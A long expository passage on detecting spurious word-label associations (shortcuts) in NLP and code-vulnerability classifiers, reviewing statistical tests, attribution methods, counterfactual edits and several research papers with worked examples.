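Here p̂ is the share of the word's occurrences that have the label, p₀ is the share expected if there were no association, and *n* is the number of occurrences. This table applies both measures to an invented training set of 20,000 functions, half of them vulnerable:

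| Word | Functions with the word | Share vulnerable | PMI | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `memcpy` | 4,000 | 65% | 0.26 | 19 |
| `proj_log` | 1,000 | 80% | 0.47 | 19 |
| `buf_q7` | 1 | 100% | 0.69 | 1 |

`buf_q7` has the highest possible PMI because the only function it appears in is vulnerable. Half of all words that occur once would reach this value by chance. Gardner and colleagues note that a strict ranking by PMI would put such words at the top, so earlier researchers chose arbitrary minimum counts. The *z*-statistic factors in the count and is only 1 for `buf_q7`.

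`memcpy` and `proj_log` have the same *z*, but the share for `proj_log` is twice as far from 50%. The developers therefore need to look at the share as well. The *z* of `proj_log` is again too high, because the functions that contain it all come from one project.

The choice of p₀ matters when one label is rare, as "vulnerable" is in most real code. Suppose that 10% of all functions are vulnerable, but 20% of the 1,000 functions containing a certain word are. With p₀ = 0.5, *z* is −19 and the word looks like a strong sign of safety, but with p₀ = 0.1, *z* is +10.5 and the word looks like a sign of vulnerability. Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) set p₀ to each label's share of the data in *CKBP v2*, a dataset of commonsense statements of which about 22% are plausible, and left out words with fewer than 20 occurrences.

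### How a slight bias becomes significant

Gardner and colleagues explain where such associations come from with a simple model of data collection. A person draws examples from a source in which a certain word occurs equally often with label 0 and label 1. If an example has the word and label 0, the person rejects it with probability *r* and draws another. Among the examples drawn with the word, the half with label 1 all survive. Of the half with label 0, only a share of 1 − *r* survives. The share of label 1 among the surviving examples is therefore

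p = ½ / ( ½ + ½(1 − *r*) ) = 1/(2 − *r*)

This gives 0.5 if there is no bias and 1 if the person rejects every example with the word and label 0. In a dataset with *n* examples containing the word, the observed share with label 1 varies around p with the binomial variance p(1 − p)/*n*, which equals (1 − *r*)/((2 − *r*)²*n*). The paper prints this with the fraction (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*)² squared, apparently by mistake, but its test uses the correct variance.

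If people reject one in ten of these examples, *r* is 0.1 and *p* is 1/1.9, or 0.526. With no bias, the standard error would be 0.5/√*n*. At 100 occurrences that is 0.05, so the expected *z* is 0.5 and the test would be unlikely to detect the bias. At 10,000 occurrences the standard error is 0.005 and the expected *z* is 5.3, which would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for thousands of words. The bias is equally small in both cases, since someone who guessed the label from this word alone would be right 52.6% of the time instead of 50%.

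Collecting more data in the same way makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the bias. Gardner and colleagues define an artifact as a statistically significant deviation. They found far fewer artifacts in a random quarter of SNLI than in the full dataset, and take this as support for their result that larger datasets are more likely to have artifacts. But a random quarter has the same underlying bias and just has fewer examples to detect it with.

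The model roughly describes the outcome, whether the cause is the annotators' habits, the wording of their instructions or the choice of source texts. The team does not claim that people reject examples as the model describes.

### Thousands of words in SNLI

Gardner and colleagues computed *z* for about 28,000 words in SNLI, setting p₀ to 1/3 because the dataset has three labels. They used a significance level of 0.01 with a Bonferroni correction, which requires a *z* of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times passes if about 57% of its occurrences have the same label, while one that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%.

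They found a very large number of significant words, many more than PMI would indicate. Some are well-known artifacts such as "nobody", which almost always goes with contradiction. Others are among the most common words in English, such as "for" and "to", which had the highest *z* for the neutral label, and "there", which had the highest for entailment. The *z* values are probably somewhat too high, because the team counted each repeat of a word within an example separately, even though the repeats share a label.

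To see whether models pick up these associations, the team assigned each word with at least 20 occurrences to the label for which its *z* was highest. For each label they took the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest. They gave a trained model each word alone, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged its confidence in the label.

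An ALBERT model trained on SNLI was more confident for the high-*z* words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference was 2.2 points for entailment.

So the models had learned something about these words, but the experiment has two limitations. A single word paired with an empty sentence is a very unnatural input, and the team acknowledges that a model may treat the word differently in context. The differences are also averages over 50 words, so a few extreme words like "nobody" could account for much of the 12.5 points. The result therefore doesn't show that weakly associated words such as "for" matter individually.

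### Combining word counts with attributions

Attributions describe a model and word counts describe its training data, so it makes sense to look for words that stand out in both. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) do this in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*. They measure association with local mutual information (LMI), which multiplies PMI by the frequency of the word and label together:

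LMI(*w*, *y*) = p(*w*, *y*) · log( p(*y* | *w*) / p(*y*) )

Leaving out a constant factor, LMI in the invented training set is 2,600 × 0.26 = 682 for `memcpy`, 800 × 0.47 = 376 for `proj_log` and 0.69 for `buf_q7`. `buf_q7`, which occurs once, drops to the bottom, but LMI is strongly biased towards common words.

The researchers used MultiNLI and FEVER, a dataset in which a model checks claims against evidence. For each label, they ranked all words by LMI and called the top 5% the head of the distribution. They then computed integrated gradients for every training example and checked whether the highest-scoring words were in the head.

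| Examples with a head word among the | MultiNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| highest-scoring word | 25.3% | 10.8% |
| two highest | 51.3% | 26.9% |
| three highest | 66.0% | 31.4% |

The table alone doesn't support Du and colleagues' conclusion that the models rely too heavily on head words. The head consists mostly of function words, punctuation, numbers and negations, which make up a large part of any English text. If a quarter of the words in MultiNLI belong to the head, picking words at random would select head words about as often as integrated gradients did. The team did not report this comparison. They also computed the attributions from the encoder's output, where each word's representation already contains information from its neighbours.

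Two other results are stronger. The researchers gave each training example a shortcut score based on how closely its attributions matched LMI and how early the model learned it. They then retrained the model with less confident target labels for high-scoring examples. Accuracy on the hard part of MultiNLI rose from 75.4% to 77.1%. When they assigned the same scores to examples at random, it fell to 73.7%. The scores therefore contain some information about which examples encourage shortcuts, though not about which words do.

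They also planted a rare type of quotation mark at the start of the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment examples. The trained model then answered "entailment" for every hard test example with this mark, whatever the sentences meant. Evidently, a perfect association can override everything else, even if most examples of the class don't contain the shortcut.

### Comparing several datasets

A second dataset for the same task gives another way to separate shortcuts from useful words. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, assume that "good" helps to predict sentiment in any kind of review, while "Spielberg" helps only with films. Their method has three steps:

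1. Average each word's attention score over all inputs, with a sign for the predicted class, and take the logarithm after normalising. Subtract λ/log(1 + count) to penalise rare words, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
2. Apply the same model to a second dataset, rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtract. Words that matter much more in the first dataset become suspects.
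3. Replace each suspect with synonyms, and keep it if the model's accuracy changes by more than a set amount.

The third step is meant to keep words such as "delicious", which is a good sign of a positive restaurant review but rarely appears in film reviews.

To check the lists, the team asked three online workers about each word, with sample sentences, whether it determined the sentiment. If not, the word counted as a true shortcut. This is the share of true shortcuts among the top 50 words:

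| After step | Film reviews (SST2) | Restaurant reviews (Yelp) | Kitchen products (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Attention | 2% | 18% | 78% |
| 2. Second dataset | 4% | 30% | 100% |
| 3. Synonyms | 32% | 56% | 100% |

Integrated gradients gave similar final results, with 34% for film reviews and 60% for restaurants. The penalty for rare words had more influence than the team suggests. Raising λ, which sets this penalty, from 4 to 10 replaced 44% of the top 50 words, though they call the method not very sensitive to λ.

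The workers judged only whether a word ought to determine the sentiment, without seeing whether the model relied on it. Most of the confirmed kitchen shortcuts are product words and brand names such as "Pyrex" and "Cuisinart". The original model was already 99.15% accurate on kitchen reviews with confirmed shortcuts, and retraining with the words masked didn't change that, so most of these words probably did little harm. On film reviews, masking the shortcuts raised accuracy from 71.5% to 72.8%.

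A test with a known answer is more convincing. The team used a set of surgeons' and physicians' biographies from which other researchers had removed most female surgeons and male physicians, so that gendered words predicted the occupation. Of 12 such words, the team's method placed 6 in its top 10 and 9 in its top 50.

### Searching for patterns that hold widely

In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) argue that a word isn't harmless just because it matters in many datasets. For example, "good" is useful almost everywhere, but a model that ignores the "not" in "not good" still misuses it. They therefore search for patterns of one or more words that lead to a particular prediction, and test these patterns on data outside the training distribution.

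They start with an input and mask its tokens one by one, beginning with the lowest integrated gradients score, until the prediction changes. The tokens left just before the change form the trigger. If masking everything except "don't" and "like" still gives a negative prediction, but masking "don't" as well changes it, the pattern is "don't, like → negative". The team calls a pattern a shortcut if it meets three conditions:

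- On outside data, the model predicts the pattern's label for more than 50% of the examples with the trigger. This share is the pattern's generality.
- On data like the training data, more than 70% of these predictions are correct.
- On outside data, the model's F1 on examples with the trigger is more than 5 points below its F1 on all examples.

They also require at least 100 outside examples that contain the trigger. They applied the search to a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI, with ANLI (a harder inference dataset) as outside data, and to another trained on tweets, with Amazon reviews as outside data.

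| Pattern | Generality | Correct on familiar data | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "never" in the hypothesis → contradiction | 80.3% | 99.3% | −9.0 |
| "not" in the hypothesis → contradiction | 55.0% | 94.5% | −55.6 |
| "soon" in the hypothesis → neutral | 64.1% | 100.0% | −6.5 |
| "worst" → negative | 97.5% | 81.7% | −25.4 |
| "Excellent" → positive | 96.2% | 100.0% | −7.2 |

The pattern for "not" is the most alarming. The inference model's F1 on ANLI was 77.8 overall but only about 22 on examples with this trigger. Earlier work had not reported "soon", which shows the benefit of searching without a fixed list.

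Generality doesn't show that the word causes the prediction, because a review with "worst" usually contains other complaints. The drop in F1 is also ambiguous. If F1 averages over the three classes, and nearly all reviews with "worst" are negative, a few errors on the rare positive and neutral ones can lower it sharply. Haraguchi and colleagues found that neutral Amazon reviews often mix praise with complaints, and they suspect that the model reacts to one and ignores the other. They acknowledge having no independent way to confirm the patterns they found.

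### Datasets that share their artifacts

Both methods assume that the second dataset doesn't contain the same shortcut, which is doubtful when both datasets were collected in the same way. MultiNLI and ANLI are closely related, so a habit shared by their annotators would look like a general fact about language. Wang and colleagues compared the kitchen reviews with electronics reviews, and both came from Amazon. A word that reflects how people write on Amazon would be important in both, so their second step would discard it as genuine.

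Gardner and colleagues note that hiring more annotators can weaken the association between a word and a label if the annotators have different habits. If one person overuses "sleeping" in contradictions and another overuses it in entailments, the two habits partly cancel out. But annotators who all read the same instructions can have similar habits, and hiring more of them won't remove the resulting association.

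Data from a very different source are therefore more informative. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words are associated with the contradiction label in crowdsourced inference data, but not in more natural text. This is consistent with crowd workers' habit of writing contradictions by simply negating the premise.

The developers face the opposite problem with `proj_log`. The word is absent from other projects, so it will look like a shortcut in any comparison between them. The same would happen to `proj_copy`, a hypothetical project function that copies memory without checking its size, even though a classifier would have good reason to react to it. Comparing projects can show that a word is local, but not whether its link to the label is legitimate.

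### When an association is spurious

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position. They call a task a competency problem if no single word gives any information about the label, and argue that language understanding tasks should meet this condition. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also follow a negation or be sarcastic, and so judges the whole text. On this view, every association between a single word and a label is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and positive reviews.

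The team limits this claim to testing whether a machine understands how people express sentiment, where "amazing" would let it find the right label from a single word. Using that word is helpful if developers only want to sort film reviews accurately. The strict standard is therefore mainly about what datasets should measure, and a developer who applied it to an ordinary classifier would object to nearly every word the classifier uses.

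*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) separates two questions that the strict standard combines, whether a word gives information about the label and whether the correct label would stay the same if someone changed the word, a property called counterfactual invariance. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might appear more often in positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it, so only "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense.

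He uses a small artificial language to show that neither property implies the other. Each sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, and the sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective. Associations can arise in three ways:

- **Writers prefer some subjects.** If 70% of sentences about pizza are positive, "pizza" predicts positive sentiment without affecting it.
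- **Writers negate one kind of sentence more often.** If they use "was not" more in negative reviews, "not" predicts negative sentiment.
- **Writers rarely negate at all.** If they negate 10% of both positive and negative sentences, "not" gives no information on its own. But positive adjectives then appear in 90% of positive sentences and only 10% of negative ones.

To make all the words uninformative, writers would have to negate exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones, saying "was not terrible" as often as "was great". Even then, replacing "great" with "terrible" would reverse the correct label. A word can thus affect the label without predicting it, or the reverse. Eisenstein concludes that people can't identify harmful associations from statistics alone and also need to know something about the task.

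### Necessary words and irrelevant words

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses the idea of changing a word to define two probabilities, both about the correct label rather than the model's prediction.

- The probability of necessity applies to examples that contain the word and have label *y*. It is the chance that the correct label changes if another word that fits the context replaces it.
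- The probability of sufficiency applies to examples that have neither the word nor label *y*. It is the chance that the correct label becomes *y* if someone inserts the word.

"Titanic" in a film review has a probability of necessity and a probability of sufficiency near zero, so a classifier should ignore it. "Not" in a contradiction often has a high probability of necessity, because removing it usually removes the contradiction. Its probability of sufficiency is low, because adding it to an arbitrary example often doesn't create a contradiction. Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency, so both words count as spurious. A classifier still has to use "not", but it should use it together with the rest of the sentence.

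The distinction between irrelevant and necessary features affects repairs. The team added "!!" to a quarter of MultiNLI examples, 90% of them neutral. They compared this irrelevant feature with word overlap, where the hypothesis repeats most of the premise's words. Such overlap is necessary for many entailments. For each feature, they balanced the labels among examples with and without it, trained RoBERTa on one group and tested it on the other. For "!!", performance differed little between the groups. But a model trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, although overlap had not predicted the label in training.

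Similarly, removing "!!" from the model's internal representation hardly affected accuracy, while removing overlap reduced it substantially. This supports the warning against deleting a word merely because it predicts a label. However, overlap is a relation between two sentences and differs from "!!" in many ways besides necessity, so the experiment doesn't prove that removing any necessary word would reduce accuracy.

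It is also difficult to measure whether a model wrongly treats a necessary feature as sufficient. RoBERTa correctly classified 93.6% of non-entailments with high overlap in MultiNLI, but only 56.2% in HANS, a test set built to expose this shortcut. HANS also contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice, so overlap may not explain the whole difference.

### Why balancing cannot settle it

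If single-word associations are the problem, one could try to remove them all from the training data. Schwartz and Stanovsky show with a training set of four examples why this doesn't work:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets the strict standard. A model can still memorise the pairs and learn that "very good" means positive, which gives the wrong answer for "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would require adding an example of each pair with the opposite label, such as "very good" labelled negative. The labels would then be random, and no model could learn anything. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether real datasets have a useful point between these two extremes.

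Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that people should look for one. Readers often lack context and fall back on the usual meaning of a word, and a model without such defaults would handle ordinary language worse. But defaults can also mislead, as when they gave a RoBERTa sentiment model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film. The model answered "positive" with 99.99% confidence, and three gradient methods each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most important words. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather have models decline to answer in such cases than lose the usual meaning of "great".

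They make an exception for social biases. Even if a group's name predicts a label in real text, they see good reason to prevent a model from using it as a default.

### The same standards applied to three words

All four papers are about language, so applying them to code requires some interpretation.

| Standard | "amazing" | `memcpy` | `proj_log` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues: no single word may predict the label | Spurious as a test of understanding, useful for sorting reviews | Spurious as a test of understanding code, useful for finding flaws | Spurious as a test, and useful only within the project |
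| Eisenstein: does changing the word change the correct label? | Often, so the link is causal | Sometimes, so the link is partly causal | Apparently never, so the link is spurious |
| Joshi and colleagues: is the word necessary or sufficient? | Often necessary, not always sufficient | Necessary for some flaws, rarely sufficient | Neither |
| Schwartz and Stanovsky: is the word worth keeping as a default? | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

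Whether `memcpy` should affect the label depends on the function. If a function copies too many bytes, replacing `memcpy` with a call that checks the size can remove the flaw, so the word is necessary there. If the flaw is elsewhere, replacing the call leaves the function vulnerable. Inserting a `memcpy` with a correct length into a safe function leaves it safe. A good classifier should therefore react to `memcpy` but also check the length. One that marks every function with `memcpy` as vulnerable has learned a shortcut from a legitimate clue.

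The strict and causal standards give the same answer for `proj_log`, as long as the function only writes a message to a file. The association could have arisen because the dataset's builders took most of this project's functions from its security fixes. Balancing the labels for `proj_log` alone would not help much, because the classifier could rely on `proj_ctx` instead.

But a logging function can be dangerous. If `proj_log` passes its argument to C's `printf` as the format string, an attacker who controls the message may be able to read or overwrite memory. Replacing the call could then make a vulnerable function safe, and `proj_log` would be a legitimate clue even though the word counts would be the same. To rule this out, the developers have to read the code of `proj_log`.

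## Testing reliance by changing the word

Suppose the developers have read the code of `proj_log` and found that it only writes messages to a file. They then have to change the word and run the classifier again to find out whether the classifier relies on it.

### Renaming `proj_log`

The developers rename `proj_log` to `fn_a` in each of the 100 functions that contain it, because deleting the name would leave code that doesn't compile. The program still does the same thing, so the correct label can't change. The predicted probability of "vulnerable" falls by 0.12 on average.

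Part of this drop may have nothing to do with `proj_log`, because any unfamiliar name could disturb the classifier. In a second copy of each function, the developers therefore rename a control word of similar frequency and position. This lowers the probability by 0.04. For each function, the difference between the two drops is

*D* = [p(original) − p(`proj_log` renamed)] − [p(original) − p(control renamed)] = p(control renamed) − p(`proj_log` renamed)

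The average of *D* is 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08. If its standard deviation across functions is 0.20, the standard error is 0.20/√100 = 0.02, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.12. This interval excludes zero, so the classifier's output depends on the name `proj_log`, at least for functions of this kind from this project. If the classifier also relies on the control word, 0.08 is too low, so it is safer to use several control words.

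The size of the drop also depends on how certain the classifier already was. Lowering the logit by 1 takes a probability of 0.73 down to 0.50, but a probability of 0.98 only down to 0.95. When the classifier is already sure about a function, any single edit will barely change the probability, so it helps to report the change in the logit as well.

### What each edit changes besides the word

No edit to ordinary language is as clean as renaming an identifier in code. This table shows how five common edits could affect a test of whether a hate speech classifier relies on the word "women".

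| Edit | Example | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "I hate women" becomes "I hate" | Grammar and length |
| Masking | A mask token replaces "women" | The classifier sees a token that was absent when it learned the task |
| Substitution | "I hate women" becomes "I hate crying" | The correct label, and the new word has associations of its own |
| Insertion into a neutral input | "I live with two friends" becomes "I live with two women" | The original word is gone, and the rest of the sentence gives no sign of hate |
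| Counterfactual edit that keeps the label | "I hate women" becomes "I hate anyone female" | An equivalent expression takes the word's place |

The first three edits test whether a word is necessary for the prediction, and insertion tests whether it is sufficient. Joshi and colleagues define necessity and sufficiency for the correct label, but here both terms refer to the classifier's output. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "I hate women". A good classifier should treat "women" as necessary there, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but not as sufficient, because merely mentioning women isn't hateful.

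To estimate necessity and sufficiency, the team hides random sets of words in a sentence and has a version of GPT-2 fill each gap with one to seven words. Necessity is roughly how often the prediction changes when the tested word is among those replaced. Sufficiency is roughly how often the classifier still labels the sentence hateful when that word stays and others change. The team trained GPT-2 only on harmless text because it might otherwise put an insult next to "women", and the classifier would react to the insult.

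They applied this to six BERT classifiers, using openly hateful sentences from HateCheck, a test suite built from templates. They then measured how often each classifier flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same group. These are some of the results for classifiers trained on two datasets, Founta2018 and Davidson2017:

| Classifier and word | Necessity | Sufficiency | SHAP | Harmless sentences flagged |
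|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate labels, "women" | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2% |
| Founta, hate labels, "Muslims" | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse labels, "Muslims" | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse labels, "Muslims" | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 22% |

Only removing words would show little difference between "women" and "Muslims" in the Founta hate classifier, since both are necessary for its hate predictions. Only the sufficiency scores show that "Muslims" alone is often enough. SHAP also separates these two words, but it gives "Muslims" nearly the same score in the two abuse classifiers, although one flags more than three times as many harmless sentences. LIME averaged −0.002 for "Muslims" in another classifier that flagged 78% of the harmless sentences. The comparison covers only six classifiers and two words, but it is a good reason to test insertion as well as removal.

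Low necessity scores pointed to a different fault in the Founta abuse classifier, whose predictions apparently depended on hostile tone and little on the target. It had the lowest necessity scores for both groups combined, and it flagged 37% of abusive remarks about objects, such as a sentence about hating cauliflower.

The generated replacements can also change more than intended. For a sentence calling a group the dumbest people, the model produced "I don't believe that American people are the dumbest people." If the prediction changes, either the new group or the added negation could be the reason. Developers should read a sample of the edited sentences before trusting the averages.

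### How unnatural inputs mislead

Deleting or masking a word creates an input unlike anything in the training data. If the output changes, the classifier may be reacting to the strange input rather than to the loss of the word. Masking can cause this problem even in a classifier built on BERT. BERT was pretrained to predict masked words, but Balkır and colleagues point out that the classifier saw no masks during fine-tuning.

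A method called Input Marginalization tries to keep the text natural. It asks BERT for likely words *w* in the empty place, runs the classifier on each version, and averages the outputs by BERT's probabilities:

score = log-odds( *f*(*x*) ) − log-odds( Σ p(*w* | rest of the text) · *f*(*x* with *w*) )

Here *f* is the predicted probability of the class, and the log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) shows that averaging the output over BERT's replacements fails for predictable words, because BERT puts the same word back. In a sentence about hot air balloons, BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 and all other words together 0.0003. The average output can therefore differ from the original by at most 0.0003, however strongly the classifier relies on "hot". The problem is common, since BERT guessed the missing word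 correctly 49% to 65% of the time on three datasets.

The same team questions whether single-word tests need natural replacements at all. They measured how many percentage points of accuracy BERT classifiers lost after different edits:

| Edit | Film reviews (SST) | Inference (e-SNLI) | Question answering (MultiRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One word replaced by BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
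| About half the words deleted, as in LIME | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Deleting one word seems to disrupt these classifiers little on average, but that average covers all kinds of words, and removing a verb may do more damage than removing an adjective. Comparing the suspected word with control words of the same kind partly controls for this difference. Keeping the text natural matters more when many words are missing. Using BERT to fill the gaps in LIME's copies gave slightly better rankings in tests that removed the top-ranked words from the data and retrained the classifier.

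Retraining on the altered texts avoids testing a classifier on unfamiliar inputs. However, it shows whether the removed words carried useful information, not whether the original classifier used them.

Pham and colleagues also found that a test favors the attribution method that uses the same kind of edit. When they deleted each method's top-ranked words, the deletion-based method did best and Input Marginalization did worst. When they had BERT replace those words instead, Input Marginalization did best. Developers who find a suspicious word by deleting it should therefore confirm it with another kind of edit.

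### When either of two words is enough

Removing a word can have no effect even if the classifier relies on it. Suppose the invented classifier gives a function a probability of 0.9 if it contains `proj_log`, `proj_ctx` or both, and 0.5 if it contains neither. If a function contains both names, removing just one leaves the probability at 0.9. A different classifier might give 0.9 only if both names are present, in which case removing either one would change the probability.

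| Names left unchanged | Either name is enough | Both names are needed |
|---|---|---|
| `proj_log` and `proj_ctx` | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only `proj_ctx` | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Only `proj_log` | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When either name alone is enough to raise the probability, renaming only one changes nothing, so a developer who tests them separately would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on neither. Renaming both lowers the probability by 0.4. Insertion would also reveal the reliance, because adding either name to a function that has neither raises the probability by 0.4.

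When both names are needed, the tests give the opposite results. Renaming either one lowers the probability by the full 0.4, but inserting only one has no effect. The effects of renaming each one separately add up to 0.8, twice the effect of renaming both.

The developers can tell these cases apart by running all four versions and computing the interaction:

interaction = p(both) − p(only `proj_ctx`) − p(only `proj_log`) + p(neither)

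This is −0.4 if either name is enough, +0.4 if both are needed, and 0 if their effects add up. Each additional word doubles the number of versions, so the method suits small groups of words that often appear together.

Natural text is highly redundant, which probably helps explain why deleting one word reduces accuracy so little, especially in MultiRC, where examples average 299 tokens. Redundancy can also affect a model's internal features. Xie and Al-Moubayed made 100 pairs of sentences by deleting the only sentiment word or adding a clause with a clear sentiment. They then measured how well SHAP ranked the features that had changed above those that hadn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions, although the language model's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs. They suspect that a deletion changes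 many features, each by too little to detect, and warn that finding no effect from one feature doesn't prove that no features are involved.

Switching off parts of the model, as Eshuijs and colleagues did with attention heads, has the same weakness if other parts can take over.

### Looking for errors on unchanged inputs

The developers can also test for reliance without editing anything. If the classifier uses `proj_log` as a sign of vulnerability, it should wrongly flag safe functions more often when they contain the word.

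Suppose that 1,000 of the 2,000 test functions are safe, and 20 of these contain `proj_log`. The classifier flags 8 of the 20 (40%) and 147 of the other 980 (15%). A two-proportion test compares the rates:

*z* = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / √( *r*(1 − *r*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀) )

Here *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the two error rates, *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of functions, and *r* is the error rate across all 1,000 safe functions, 0.155. The result is 0.25/0.082, or about 3.1, which has a one-sided p-value of about 0.001.

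All these inputs are natural, but only the label is held fixed. Safe functions with `proj_log` may also contain `proj_ctx`, or be longer and harder to judge. Renaming changes only the word but can produce unnatural inputs, so the two tests complement each other. The error-rate test also takes little effort, so it can screen many words before anyone edits an input. It works best on held-out data, because a classifier can memorise the labels of its training examples and make few errors on them.

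### From data patterns to tested shortcuts

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combine a search of the training data, an error-rate screen and counterfactual edits. They applied the method to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI:

1. **Propose patterns.** GPT-4o reads batches from a balanced sample of 5,000 training examples without their labels. It describes surface patterns and writes each one as a line of Python that returns true or false for any example. One rule, for instance, checks whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list of negations. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code.
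2. **Test the link to a label.** The rules run on 70% of the sample. Fisher's exact test compares each pattern with each label, and the Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate to 5%. The odds ratio must be at least 1.5.
3. **Replicate.** Each surviving link must be significant again, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5, on the other 30%. The method then drops patterns that are nearly universal for a label or predict it poorly, merges similar ones and keeps the ten with the best scores.
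4. **Screen the model's errors.** Among examples with a different correct label, the model must predict the associated label more often when the pattern is present than when it is absent, with p < 0.01.
5. **Edit the examples.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern and keep the correct label. The Python rule checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without knowing what it should be. GPT-4o gets feedback on rejected edits and tries again.
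6. **Compare the predictions.** A paired t-test compares the model's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. To confirm reliance, the probability must fall by more than 3 percentage points on average, with p < 0.01.

The odds ratio divides the odds of a label when the pattern is present by its odds when the pattern is absent. For *n* edited examples, the paired t-test computes

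*t* = average change / (standard deviation of the changes / √*n*)

The search began with 625 candidate patterns. These are the ten that reached the edits, with the average change in BERT's probability in percentage points:

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Examples edited | Change | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over 50% word overlap | Entailment | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
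| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.1 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
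| "and", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Words such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The method confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and each model's verdicts were the same across three training seeds. All ten patterns passed the error-rate screen for both models, so the edits alone determined which patterns were confirmed.

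The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed for both models, but its odds ratio rests on very few examples. Its reported frequency and precision imply that it occurred in about six of the 1,500 held-out examples, five of them contradictions. Those odds are 5 to 1, against about 1 to 2 for the other examples, which gives the ratio of 10. If the pattern had no link to the label, each of the six would be a contradiction with a probability of about one third. The probability of at least five would be

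6 · (1/3)⁵ · (2/3) + (1/3)⁶ = 13/729 = 0.018

Fisher's test gives almost exactly this value. Ravuru and Srivastava report the same 0.018 as corrected for multiple testing, but the match suggests it is uncorrected.

### How far to trust the edits

A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MultiNLI and half from a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity. The correct label stayed the same in 94 of them. Five of the six failures were MultiNLI edits, such as one that changed "never" to "rarely".

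A 10% failure rate could explain the effects for the contradiction patterns without any shortcut. If a tenth of the edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the model correctly lowered its probability of contradiction by 80 points for those, the average would fall by 8 points, which is about the size of those effects. However, the reviewer considered the five cases borderline, and RoBERTa's results are some evidence against this explanation. RoBERTa was tested on the same edits, and its probabilities fell by less than 3 points for the three patterns confirmed only for BERT. If changed labels had caused BERT's drops, RoBERTa's probabilities should have fallen too.

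If an example contained several of the patterns, GPT-4o tried to remove them all in one edit, so the measured change is the effect of the whole edit. Ravuru and Srivastava call this change an upper bound on the contribution of each pattern, but that holds only if all the patterns push the prediction in the same direction. If removing one pattern lowers the probability by 10 points and removing another raises it by 6, the joint edit lowers it by only 4.

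All ten patterns found in the toxicity data passed for both models when the edits removed them jointly. Removing interjections together with other patterns lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 points, but the effect of removing only the interjections was not significant (p = 0.068).

Retraining provides separate evidence that BERT used some of the patterns. Training methods that discourage reliance on them raised its accuracy on HANS, the test set where word overlap is misleading, from 52.4% to as much as 65.0%. Much of this gain may be possible without the edits, since one of these methods reached 60.5% in a single training run using ten words chosen by PMI, compared with an average of 63.8% using the confirmed patterns.

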